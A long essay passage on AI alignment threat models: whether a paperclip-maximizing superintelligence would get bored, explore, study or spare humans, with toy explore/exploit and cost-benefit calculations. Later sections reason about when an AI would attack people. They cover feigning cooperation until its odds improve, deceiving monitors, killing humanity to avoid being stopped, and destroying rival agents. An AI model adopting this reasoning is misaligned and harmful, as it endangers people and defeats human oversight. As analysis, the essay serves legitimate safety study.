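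Yudkowsky argues that people tolerate repetition in very basic activities, such as breathing, and in very general ones, such as thinking, but want novelty in between, where an activity can still teach them something. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because each one looks different. Then it learns to watch its own code run and sees the same routines evaluate positions and sort moves every time. He concludes that a mind may be better off not getting bored by repetition at some levels of its own workings.

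The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had linked interest to learning a month earlier in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He argues that data interest an observer only while the observer is learning to compress them, or describe them more briefly. A million random digits are dull because no rule shortens them, but digits that follow a hidden rule become interesting as someone discovers it, then dull again when there is nothing more to discover. Schmidhuber derives curiosity, art, science and jokes from a drive to keep improving compression. His theory may describe well how a curious agent behaves, but it doesn't show that an agent built to make paperclips would be curious.

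Yudkowsky counts boredom among the means that natural selection turned into ends. It made our ancestors explore, and people now want novelty for its own sake. Every agent has to divide its effort between exploration (trying new options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). But boredom is only one way to make an agent explore, and Yudkowsky thinks an ideal agent would have better ways. He therefore warns against concluding that every rational agent will sometimes get bored and go exploring.

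He expects a paperclip maximizer to put some resources into looking for better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. Meanwhile, it would keep repeating the best method it had. As further thinking produced smaller improvements, it would put fewer resources into thinking and more into making paperclips.

His essay *Value is Fragile*, from later the same month, applies this to minds that are nearly human. A mind with almost all our values but no dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it for as long as the universe allowed. In the comments, Yudkowsky rated the chance of human-like boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximizer. A reader asked for the arguments behind these ratings.

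### How long should an agent explore?

Part of the argument comes from a simple model in which an agent has T rounds and a large supply of options. Each option has a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and one trial reveals it. The agent follows an explore-then-commit rule, trying n different options once each and then using the best of them in all the remaining rounds.

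The n trials earn 1/2 each on average. The best of n options has an average payoff of n/(n + 1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point lies one gap below 1. The expected total is therefore

V(n) = n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1)

which rearranges to

V(n) = T + 1 − n/2 − (T + 1)/(n + 1)

Each extra trial increases n/2, the price of exploring. It also reduces (T + 1)/(n + 1), the price of settling for an inferior option. The total is greatest where the two effects cancel, when (T + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/2, so

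n = √(2T + 2) − 1

With 1,000 rounds, the agent should try about 44 options. It earns about 22 during the trials, then uses the best one, worth about 0.978, for the remaining 956 rounds, for a total of about 957. It would expect 905 if it tried only 10 options and 896 if it tried 200.

| Rounds in total | Options to try | Share of rounds spent exploring | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
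| 100 | 13 | 13% | 0.873 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 0.957 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 0.9986 |

An agent with more time tries more options, but it needs roughly four times as many rounds to justify trying twice as many. With a million rounds, it repeats the same option in more than 99.8 per cent of them. An agent with little time left should hardly explore at all, and Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better for this reason.

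Choosing n in advance is wasteful, since an agent that finds an option worth 0.99 on its third trial should stop searching. An adaptive rule does better, such as committing to the first option worth more than 1 − 1/√T. With 1,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.968 and the agent needs about 32 trials on average. Its total reward is about 969, compared with 957 for a fixed n. In this case, the better rule makes the agent start repeating itself sooner.

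### Tyler's reply

These results assume that the options are of a fixed and known kind. The agent knows that nothing yields more than 1, and no option gets better or worse with time. Tim Tyler objected to much the same assumption in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*. An efficient agent in a large, mostly unexplored space avoids searching the same region twice, which he regarded as the main behavioural sign of boredom. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer stops avoiding repetition only because it has run out of space to search. Tyler concluded that boredom is itself a universal instrumental value. He later added that learning how to expand through the galaxy would take a very long time, because it would require very large experiments.

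One change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that payoffs have no ceiling, and that the best of n options is worth about √n. Ignoring the small amount earned during the trials, the agent's total is roughly

(T − n) × √n

and this is greatest when n = T/3. The agent now explores for a third of all its rounds, whether it has a thousand or a million. How much of its time an efficient agent spends on novelty therefore depends on how quickly its best discovery goes on improving.

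There is probably a limit to how many paperclips a paperclip maximizer can make, because it can reach only a finite amount of matter and each paperclip needs some minimum number of atoms. But it may not know how close its best method comes to that limit, and it might sensibly search for a better one for a very long time before the expected improvement no longer justified the effort. Tyler could therefore be right about how it behaves for the first million years, and Yudkowsky about how it behaves after that.

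Payoffs may also change if the agent has rivals. A LessWrong commenter argued that a mind with competitors cannot stop learning, because they keep altering its environment. He pointed out that parrots, dogs and humans suffer from monotony, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to live longer and in more varied conditions, so they have more need to learn. He thought continued competition would rule out a world run by paperclip makers. This is a good objection to a model with fixed payoffs, but it doesn't apply to the case Yudkowsky had in mind, a single AI that has already defeated everyone else.

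Part of the disagreement is about the word "boredom". One critic said that, as Tyler used the word, an efficient machine would experience hunger whenever it needed to eat. Tyler answered that he meant only observable behaviour, such as giving up a repetitive activity. An article in Scientific American similarly defines boredom by its function, which is to alert an agent that its situation is unsatisfactory and push it to do something else. In this sense, a paperclip maximizer that abandons a fruitless line of research might be bored.

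But a paperclip maximizer would not be bored by the same things as a person. Someone who had found the best way to make a paperclip and used it a million times would want to stop. The maximizer would carry on, because the next paperclip is worth as much to it as the first. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought people also rarely tire of an activity while it serves a goal they care about. If so, making paperclips should never bore an agent that wants nothing else. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the same answer about a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes.

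Other readers doubted that humans are as fond of novelty as Yudkowsky claimed. One said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years, as long as they keep gaining money and status, and that they want new cars mainly for show. Someone replied by asking whether these people eat the same food every day or watch the same film whenever they go to the cinema. Tyler also noted that most people don't get bored of food and sex, which suggests that human boredom is partly a response to what is useful. That may well be true, but a paperclip maximizer would lack the rest of human boredom, such as the wish to see a new film when there is nothing to gain from it.

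In a later interview, which Tyler quoted in 2011, Yudkowsky accepted that the problem of exploration and exploitation has a convergent solution, but said it leads to a future that people would regard as boring and worthless. Tyler called that prediction a bare assertion. By then both agreed that capable agents explore, but they disagreed about whether anyone would like the result.

### Hard problems and solved games

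Later defenders of the paperclip maximizer have argued that its problems would be hard enough to keep its activities varied. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that fruit flies and coast guards both search by Lévy flights (paths of many short moves and a few long ones), which he said are mathematically optimal. He considered boredom a rough version of the best search method and concluded that a superintelligence would have a better version. He added that the maximizer would never run out of interesting mathematics if filling the universe with paperclips ever depended on undecidable problems, for which no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

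*The Last Paperclip*, a short story on LessWrong, dramatizes this view. An AI called A escapes from the solar system and fights a long war against D, an AI that serves humans. A spreads so far that its parts lose contact with each other, and they quarrel over which probe design is best, though the question has no answer. In the comments, the author admitted to having "cheated" by giving D enough of a head start to flee from A forever, and granted that A would be much duller if some trick of physics let it turn everything into paperclips at once.

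Another commenter expected a paperclip maximizer to prove theorems, study history, develop advanced technology and practise for meetings with aliens. Its biography might be more interesting than all the books humans have written. Arun suggests that it might run agents with different software so that rival approaches could compete, and perhaps allow them play and art to sustain creative thought. He also expects that without a central authority to enforce paperclip production, machines that copied themselves faster would take over, and the paperclips would become a relic. That world might be interesting, but it would no longer contain a paperclip maximizer. A maximizer would therefore have a strong reason to prevent such drift. Arun also says that humans might not exist in that world.

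Evidence from games suggests that an efficient search for new ideas does not resemble human creativity. One critic observed that when a professional Go player crushes an opponent, the board ends up as a regular grid of stones. Databases of perfect chess endgames contain few of the tactics that people admire. Most of the moves make no sense to anyone, except that a complete search shows they win. According to the same critic, researchers have found that in many games weak players have few coherent strategies, middling players have a great many, and players near perfection have fewer again.

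The critic also gives the example of Elden Ring, a video game designed to challenge even expert players for hours. Some players have learned to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. Working out the trick was interesting, but an agent that wanted only to finish the game would then repeat the trick every time.

The comparison with games has a real weakness, because games have fixed rules and are tiny compared with the physical world, which may never be solved. But an agent can stop exploring before it solves a problem. In the model with 1,000 rounds, the agent settles for an option worth about 0.978, although it knows that better ones exist. A paperclip maximizer could likewise leave infinitely many mathematical problems unsolved because none was likely to be worth the energy. The critic similarly pointed out that an agent can often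 avoid the difficult cases of undecidable problems or work around them.

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, a property they define from the standpoint of a human observer. They may be right that an AI must be able to keep discovering things to become superhuman, but an AI with that ability would not have to keep using it forever.

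### Curiosity as a calculation

An agent that explores only while exploring is worthwhile needs a way to judge when that is. In humans, much of that judgment comes from curiosity. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another part of the book's supplement, argues that a superintelligence would more likely calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it acts. An agent could investigate because it expects to benefit, without delighting in discovery. People who think that every intelligent agent must be curious tend to overlook this possibility and compare only an agent that delights in discovery with one that never investigates anything.

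In the model with payoffs between 0 and 1, suppose the agent's best option so far yields 0.9. A new option yields 0.5 on average, so trying one gives up an average of 0.4 in that round. The new option has a 10 per cent chance of being better, and if it is, the average improvement is 0.05. The trial therefore adds an expected 0.005 to every later round. It is worth making if more than 80 rounds remain afterwards, since 80 × 0.005 = 0.4.

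When the best known option yields 0.99, trying a new one gives up an expected 0.49 and adds an expected 0.00005 per round, so it is worthwhile only if more than 9,800 rounds remain. An agent can follow this rule without enjoying discovery or disliking repetition. It explores heavily at the start, and once it stops, it never resumes, because less and less time remains to use a discovery.

The value of a real discovery is usually hard to predict. Someone who notices an odd patch of soil may dig there out of curiosity and find treasure they had no calculated reason to expect. If Anyone Builds It replies that people can think of such examples only because they already have a sense of which oddities are worth investigating. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and seeing that their hand is still attached to their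 wrist doesn't make them curious at all. An AI could study the cases in which idle curiosity proved useful, work out what they had in common, and set aside some effort for investigations with no obvious use.

A goal-directed AI might well search for new ideas more effectively than people do. Humans long accepted that thunderstorms meant Thor was angry, and many students find the real explanation of lightning tedious, although it is far more useful. Human curiosity evolved before science existed, and it often draws people to puzzles of no practical value.

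An AI that already had a good method for valuing information would gain nothing by learning to enjoy discovery. *If Anyone Builds It* compares adding that enjoyment to taking a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but the drug would not make anyone better at buying groceries, and it might leave them opening and closing the door all day.

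Some goals would require a lot of exploration. The supplement describes a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake but can judge a cheesecake only by trying it. With a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and all the resources of one galaxy trying cheesecakes, never the same kind twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best kind it had found and eat only that until the end of time. It would also have tried every technology with the slightest chance of helping during the search, so the later repetition would not mean it had overlooked something.

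The example assumes that taste stays the same once the AI has learned it, and that the AI has no built-in dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will meet these conditions or coldly calculate the value of information. They concede that large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". A system rewarded for exploring during training may come to want exploration for its own sake.

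The supplement suggests that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That makes sense if the AI regards curiosity as a means. But an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse, just as a paperclip maximizer would refuse to give up paperclips. Some AIs may therefore remain curious permanently because of how people trained them. Curiosity still wouldn't be a shared subgoal, since it would depend on training rather than on what most goals require.

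### Who would do the exploring?

Capable agents with very different goals probably share the subgoal of looking for new ideas, at least until they have a good enough method and perhaps for much longer. It doesn't follow that they would keep humans to do the looking, and a longer search doesn't make humans compare any better with artificial researchers.

Elon Musk has hoped that a curious AI would love novelty for its own sake. Such an AI would face a similar choice. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the supplement, argues that it would find far more interesting uses for our matter and energy, including creating other minds to study. It adds that if something like humans did turn out to be the most fascinating thing possible, the outcome would probably be horrible for them. An AI studying people might learn more by putting them in strange or painful situations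 than by leaving them alone.

A strong dislike of repetition could even count against humans. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes hypothetical aliens who are more easily bored than we are. They might look at one day in one person's life and never look at the rest of us. Human lives have a lot in common, and a mind that could predict most of what people do next might tire of them quickly.

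If humans were the best explorers available, and remained so, they would have a place for as long as the exploration lasted. In the model with a million rounds, that is only 0.14 per cent of the time, but a small share can still be a long time. The cheesecake eater's search takes a million years, roughly three times as long as our species has existed, and people living in the middle of it might not worry much about how it would end.

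## Keeping humans for information, and what it would cost

An agent that needed no more ideas from humans might still want to study them. Tim Tyler wrote on LessWrong that universal instrumental values "may well be enough to preserve some humans". In the comments on *Wanted*, he explained that he expected a broad range of superintelligences, including one that wanted only gold atoms, to preserve their history and run historical simulations. He didn't claim this for every superintelligence, or even for 99 per cent of those that people are likely to build.

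### What an AI could learn from humans

Tyler expected AIs to study their own origins intensely, because this would help them predict what aliens might be like. An AI that spreads through space may one day meet another civilization, which could threaten what it has built. Until then, humans would be the only known species to have evolved high intelligence and then built machines that surpassed it. A paperclip maximizer could study them to learn what sort of AI an evolved species tends to build, or how such species fight.

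*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a more recent essay, cites Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model as a reason to take aliens seriously. In this model, expanding civilizations are so rare and young that their light hasn't reached us yet. If the model is right, an AI from Earth might expect to meet such a civilization within hundreds of millions of years. Even if no aliens exist, the argument still applies as long as the AI can't rule them out.

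Tyler's critics mostly accepted that an AI would have this motive but doubted that the motive would protect anyone for long. One thought that a single generation would provide more than enough data. Tyler estimated something closer to billions of years, because he thought it would be difficult to exhaust what an AI could learn from humans. Another critic expected each additional unit of resources to bring fewer insights, especially ones the AI could act on.

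A third pointed out that an inexhaustible subject isn't necessarily the best one to study. The AI could learn about possible aliens from other AIs, which would exist anyway. It could study animals for evidence about evolution, or design new life forms to test particular hypotheses. It could also raise some humans and experiment on them, which would let it observe many scenarios rather than the single one in human history.

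Tyler answered that history is irreplaceable, and that an AI that studied only other species would miss the most interesting part of its own origin. He expected the AI to preserve a large part of our ecosystem. But he granted that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens, and said he was not overwhelmingly confident in the argument.

He is right that no experiment on new life forms could show what actually happened on Earth. This is a good reason to keep a careful record, but historians can study Rome without living Romans. People born long after the AI took over would also have little to tell it about how it came to exist.

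### Records, simulations and living people

An AI might "preserve" humanity by storing a record of it, such as brain scans and copies of libraries. It might instead simulate people, keep a few living people in something like a zoo, or leave humanity to live freely.

An AI that only wanted to know how its makers arose could use a stored record. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that such an AI might keep our brains in amber, or a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. The AI might also sell a copy to distant aliens, who might then run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a wild possibility and not a happy one.

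The AI would probably also want simulations to predict how other evolved species behave, because it could rerun history in them under different conditions. One LessWrong commenter thought that a powerful enough AI would simulate its past down to individual human minds as a normal part of thinking. Someone else objected that this implied nothing about living humans unless simulated people count as equivalent to them. Even if simulated people are conscious, they might not have good lives. One of Tyler's critics noted that an AI with purely scientific motives has no reason to make their lives long or pleasant, and that an AI that wanted to understand war would simulate wars.

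The AI would have a reason to keep people alive if it doubted its simulations. A LessWrong commenter suggested that there might be a limit to how closely any model can match the real thing. But the AI could check its models against a small human population. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* adds that future observers might value data about our evolution and culture. It also acknowledges that the AI might keep people at bare subsistence, and that this might only delay their end.

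The AI would have a reason to leave humanity free only if it needed to learn what people do when nobody interferes with them. A biologist can't learn how wild chimpanzees behave by watching caged ones, and an AI might spoil its data by ruling us. But it would still have to gain something from knowing what humans in particular do next.

| What the AI wants to know | The least it would need to keep |
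|---|---|
| How its makers arose | A stored record |
| How evolved minds behave in other conditions | Simulated people |
| Whether its records and simulations are accurate | A few living people |
| What humanity does without interference | Humanity living freely |

Tyler's argument makes it quite likely that an AI would store a record of humans, and fairly plausible that it would simulate them. It gives much weaker support to the idea that the AI would keep people alive, and hardly any to the idea that it would leave them free.

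### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk is more optimistic that an AI would value humans as a source of information. When he founded the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not", and he called this his best idea for AI safety. He repeated the claim in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain very few extra robots or solar cells, and would lose "the information associated with humanity" and the chance to see how humanity might develop. He added that these were probabilities, not certainties.

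Musk proposes to give the AI curiosity, or the understanding of the universe, as a terminal value, so his claim is not about agents with arbitrary goals. A paperclip maximizer would study humans only as far as it expected the results to help it make paperclips. Even if Musk is right, somebody has to succeed in building an AI that values understanding for its own sake.

It may be hard to train an AI to be curious in a way that preserves humans. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that developers can reward an AI for acting curious without knowing what goal it has learned. It might explore jungles and the moons of Neptune during training because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might prefer an empty solar system because it could know everything about it. Or it might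 be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because new people would complicate matters.

Alexander also argues that the plan would be bad for humans if it worked. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom helps the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. Even if it found human happiness interesting, it would eventually learn most of what there was to know about it. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments. After a thousand years, the AI might prefer to replace people with intelligent lizards.

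Patel similarly objected in the interview that humans may be more interesting than rocks, but an AI could turn us into something more interesting still. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be dull, and that an AI seeking understanding needs different types of intelligence as well as more of it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, answers that an AI that dislikes identical robots can make different ones. He also notes that an AI that wants to know how humanity will develop could find out most easily if that development stopped.

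Musk gave chimpanzees as an example of a weaker species that a stronger one has spared, since humans could exterminate them but have set aside protected zones instead. But many people protect chimpanzees because they care about them, and would continue even if there were nothing left to learn from them. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that cared only about truth would not care about humans in this way, and that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

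Musk's point that keeping humans would take few resources is harder to dismiss. Patel himself suggested that the AI might make a million varieties of robot, give them other star systems, and still leave humans on Earth. If humans use almost no resources, the AI could have reason to keep them even if it could make more interesting things. It would only need to learn something from humans that it doesn't learn from its other creations, and that is worth more than the resources humans use.

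### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth blocks only a tiny part of its light. Earth's radius is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so its share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere of that radius around the Sun:

π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives a little less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose no more than that share. Some people conclude that superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system is so large.

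In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compared expecting a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault. Arnault, the head of a luxury goods company, had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's total output. He could easily afford to give it away, but he won't send it to a stranger for no reason. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things, his money would run out before he got to most of the possible ones. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors would have slightly less energy for its other goals, so it would need some reason to leave the gap where it let light reach Earth. Even a slight terminal concern for humans could be reason enough, but that is not an instrumental value.

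Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the AI would want all the sunlight rather than stop at a few gigawatts. He defends this by arguing that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. One can reasonably dispute these predictions about companies and AI design, but a paperclip maximizer would, by definition, want all the sunlight.

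A reader of the LessWrong copy of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* agreed that *if* superintelligences don't care about us, they won't spare the sunlight. Tyler could add that an AI might want what it could learn from us even if it didn't care about us. Yudkowsky allows that Arnault would spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted the cookie, and information about humans might be worth at least as much to an AI. Yudkowsky therefore refutes the argument that an AI would spare the sunlight just because doing so takes few resources, but not the argument that even a small benefit could be worth more to it than those resources.

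### When a small benefit is enough

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans living on Earth will teach the AI something that raises its total output of paperclips by 1 part in 100,000. The expected gain, as a share of total output, is

0.001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁸

This is about 22 times the cost of the sunlight, so the AI should leave the gap. But suppose it can scan everyone first, at negligible cost, and that the scans capture 99 per cent of the value. Keeping humans on Earth then adds only the remaining 1 per cent:

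0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is less than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI scans everyone and closes the gap. With these figures, it would close the gap if the scans captured more than about 95.5 per cent of the value.

The AI might still keep people alive somewhere else. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing food and maintaining habitats would take far more, but even a thousand times as much would be only 2 × 10⁻¹², well below the remaining benefit of 10⁻¹⁰. In this example the AI would keep people alive in sealed habitats and take Earth's sunlight for itself.

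If the AI instead controlled a hundred billion stars like the Sun, Earth's sunlight would be 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ of its total energy. If a lesson about aliens helped to protect paperclips around all those stars, it would still be worth the same fraction of total output, and even the 10⁻¹⁰ left after scanning would far exceed Earth's share of the energy. The argument that keeping humans takes few resources therefore becomes stronger as the AI expands, provided that the value of the information grows with it.

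Sparing Earth would also mean giving up more than sunlight. *On eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, and that mass-energy is what a computer needs most. An AI that took the Sun apart for its mass would have to light Earth in some other way. Earth's own matter could also become paperclips. Its mass is about 1/333,000 of the Sun's, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 300 times the expected gain in the first calculation. If the AI could reach only the solar system and was short of matter rather than energy, leaving Earth intact would be a mistake by its own standard. If it could reach a hundred billion stars, Earth's matter would be a negligible share too.

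### The cost of delay

The AI has to reach those stars before it can use them, and Earth may be its first base. In the story *The Last Paperclip*, the escaped AI works out that galaxies are receding and that those beyond a certain distance are already out of reach. It therefore sends out as many probes as it can, as close to the speed of light as possible, and treats everything else as secondary.

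Suppose each year of delay loses the AI one part in five billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) of everything it could ever reach, which is roughly right for our expanding universe. If sparing humans delayed its expansion by 50 years, the loss would be 10⁻⁸, as large as the entire expected gain from keeping them. If scans had already captured 99 per cent of that gain, half a year's delay would cancel the rest. Controlling more stars doesn't help, because the loss is a share of all the matter the AI will ever have.

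How much sparing people would delay the AI depends on where it can build first. If it has to build its first factories on Earth, it may want the land under farms and cities, and sparing people would also require it to keep its industry from heating the planet beyond what they can survive. If it can send a small seed factory to Mercury or an asteroid and expand from there, sparing Earth might delay it by only a few weeks, which would lose it about 10⁻¹¹ of what it could otherwise gain.

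Humans might also be dangerous to the AI. Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that a species that has just built one superintelligence might build another if left unchecked, and that killing everyone is probably easier than protecting all of the AI's infrastructure from the new one. If sparing humans raised the AI's risk of losing everything by even one in a hundred million, that would cancel the gain of 10⁻⁸. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued against Tyler that an emerging AI might kill humanity so that someone is less likely to stop it in time. Tyler considered such wars between humans and machines grossly unrealistic because he saw the two as symbiotic.

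Another participant argued that guarding humans would take few resources compared with keeping them alive, even with several superintelligent police for each person, because the AI would already have such machines everywhere. This seems right about an AI that has filled the solar system with its own factories. A new AI might have few machines to spare, and might have to watch billions of people who still controlled power stations and armies. But it might also need those power stations, and the people who run them, in order to function.

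## Trade, cooperation and dependence on humans

An AI with nothing left to learn from humans might still have reason to seek their help or guard against harm from them. Humans run the power stations, and they can trade, make promises and carry out threats. Around 2008, a few writers made the stronger claim that cooperation, or even benevolence, is a subgoal most agents share. If they were right, a paperclip maximizer would treat humans well because doing so would help it make paperclips.

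### Is benevolence a shared subgoal?

Mark Waser, an AI researcher, proposed a universal system of ethics in a 2008 paper, arguing that cooperation helps agents with very different goals. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, Hall argues that humans have become morally better because they became smarter, and expects AIs to go further and evolve a "hyperhuman morality". Omohundro, who argued that a chess robot would rob banks, also gave a talk in 2009, *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence*, on how biologists and economists had come to study cooperation alongside competition. This is a more modest claim than Waser's or Hall's, since agents can cooperate in some situations without a general drive to do so.

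Stefan Pernar went furthest, arguing on LessWrong that compassion is a "universal rational moral value", by which he meant that any sufficiently rational mind will recognize it as a value. He combined this with Omohundro's argument that an AI will avoid counterfeit utility, such as the inflated score in the chess robot's register. Pernar concluded that a superhuman AI would regard an uncompassionate utility function as counterfeit and reinterpret it.

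This misapplies Omohundro's argument. Changing the number in the register is counterfeit success because the robot's goal is to win games, and changing the number doesn't win any. But an expected paperclip maximizer's goal is to make paperclips, so real paperclips can't be counterfeit to it, even if it makes them without compassion.

When a critic asked what assumptions he needed, Pernar began with the idea that existing is better than not existing. He argued that to make this a rule for everyone, an agent has to include others in it, so the rule becomes "ensure continued co-existence". The critic replied that this argument works only if every being prefers its own existence and wants its rules to be universal. A paperclip maximizer meets neither condition, because it would accept its own destruction if that led to more paperclips, and it doesn't care whether anyone else could follow its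 rule.

Pernar also cited historical evidence that Zoroaster, the Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus all taught compassion, although they lived far apart. He thought that evolution would eventually remove anyone who failed to adopt it. One reader answered that compassion had evolved only once, in mammals, and asked for an example from any other kind of intelligent creature. Another noted that all these teachers were human, and suggested that Pernar cite dogs, wolves and perhaps some birds instead, because they show something like a sense of justice. These animals would be better evidence, but they are social and live among others of roughly their own strength. The same reader pointed out that their behavior reveals little about how a mind would treat much weaker beings.

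A third critic borrowed an argument from Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, who asks how a just man could do better than an unjust one. The unjust man can act justly whenever that benefits him and unjustly whenever that benefits him more. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could cooperate whenever that leads to more paperclips and lose nothing by stopping when it doesn't. The critic thought cooperation makes sense for a self-improving AI only if the limit on what one AI can do is low enough that some worthwhile projects need several AIs.

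Kaj Sotala had suggested a compromise, which readers at first mistook for Pernar's own view. He thought the argument worked if many AIs developed slowly and interacted for a long time, but that if one AI took control quickly, "we simply get a paperclip maximizer". This seems right about how the AIs would treat one another, but a large group of them could cooperate for centuries without including humans.

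### When does an attack pay?

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways in which intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it.

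*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports a talk in which Joshua Fox said that one kind of benevolence comes from others' capacity to monitor, punish and reward. A shopkeeper who might cheat a customer has to consider whether the customer will notice, complain or come back. An AI has no such reason to behave well if it can deceive its monitors, survive their punishments and make for itself whatever they would give it.

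People who are kind for advantage sometimes come to value kindness itself, and an AI might change in the same way while it was weak. But by Omohundro's argument about goal preservation, a paperclip maximizer would try to prevent this change, because valuing kindness would lead it to make fewer paperclips.

An AI may be too powerful for humans to control easily but not powerful enough to be sure of defeating them. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives are less threatening in this case than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. The less likely an AI is to win, the more attractive cooperation is compared with fighting.

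A simple calculation shows how this works. Let W be the AI's utility if it attacks and wins, L its utility if it attacks and loses, and C its utility if it cooperates. If p is its probability of winning, it should attack only if

p × W + (1 − p) × L > C

which rearranges to

p > (C − L) / (W − L)

Suppose that winning a conflict with humans (W) is worth 100 to the AI, losing (L) is worth 0 and cooperating (C) is worth 60. The AI should attack if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. If humans offered it a deal worth 90, it would need a chance of more than 90 per cent. Shulman proposes that humans reduce the risk of attack this way, by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what the AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from victory. Some philosophers would let AI systems become citizens or found a democratic state of their own, which could have a similar effect.

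A paperclip maximizer is about the worst agent to bargain with. Suppose that conquest would yield 10³⁰ paperclips, defeat would yield none, and humans offer it 10²⁰. The AI should still attack if its chance of winning is more than one in ten billion. Shulman also suggests building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. If an AI wants a million paperclips and places no value on any more, humans might give it 99 per cent of its maximum possible utility, and it would then need a 99 per cent chance of victory to make war worthwhile. The designers would still have to deal with a problem Bostrom describes, in which a machine makes its 32 paperclips and then gathers resources to check the count.

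The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of winning today might have a 95 per cent chance in ten years. It would do best to cooperate for those ten years and attack afterwards, and until it attacked nobody could tell it apart from an AI that meant to cooperate forever. Comparable power gives an AI a reason to cooperate only while that balance lasts, or while the AI expects that waiting won't improve its chances.

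### Destroying all other agents

In 2008, the commenter Marcello proposed "destroy all other agents" as a universal instrumental value. He thought Yudkowsky's example of aimless driving was too gentle. He bet that Mijic had never considered destruction as a candidate, and blamed this on anthropomorphic optimism. Marcello wanted to show that a useful means needn't be right, but his example also counts against Waser and Pernar, because if the test is usefulness to many different goals, getting rid of rivals passes at least as well as being kind to them.

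Tyler's reply that war takes too many resources is compatible with Marcello's point. Having no rivals is useful to nearly any agent, but destroying them may take more resources than it gains. Suppose an AI's rivals reduce its eventual output by 1 per cent. If destroying them would take 5 per cent of its resources, it should tolerate them. Once it has grown enough to destroy them with 0.1 per cent of its resources, it should do so, unless the loss they cause has also shrunk or the AI has found a use for them.

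A LessWrong commenter objected to the idea that the strong don't trade with the weak, using mosquitoes as an example. People could give mosquitoes stored blood, perhaps from cattle or pigs, in exchange for never being bitten. Both species would gain, and he thought feeding mosquitoes would take fewer resources than exterminating them. The deal is impossible only because mosquitoes can't understand or keep an agreement. Since humans can, he argued, a large difference in power wouldn't by itself prevent trade.

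He is right about what prevents trade with mosquitoes. But someone replied that an AI would have to get rid of humans only once and could use their land and energy from then on. Mosquitoes take up hardly any space that people want. Whether the AI would rather trade with humans depends on whether it would gain more from the trade than from taking everything they use.

### Comparative advantage

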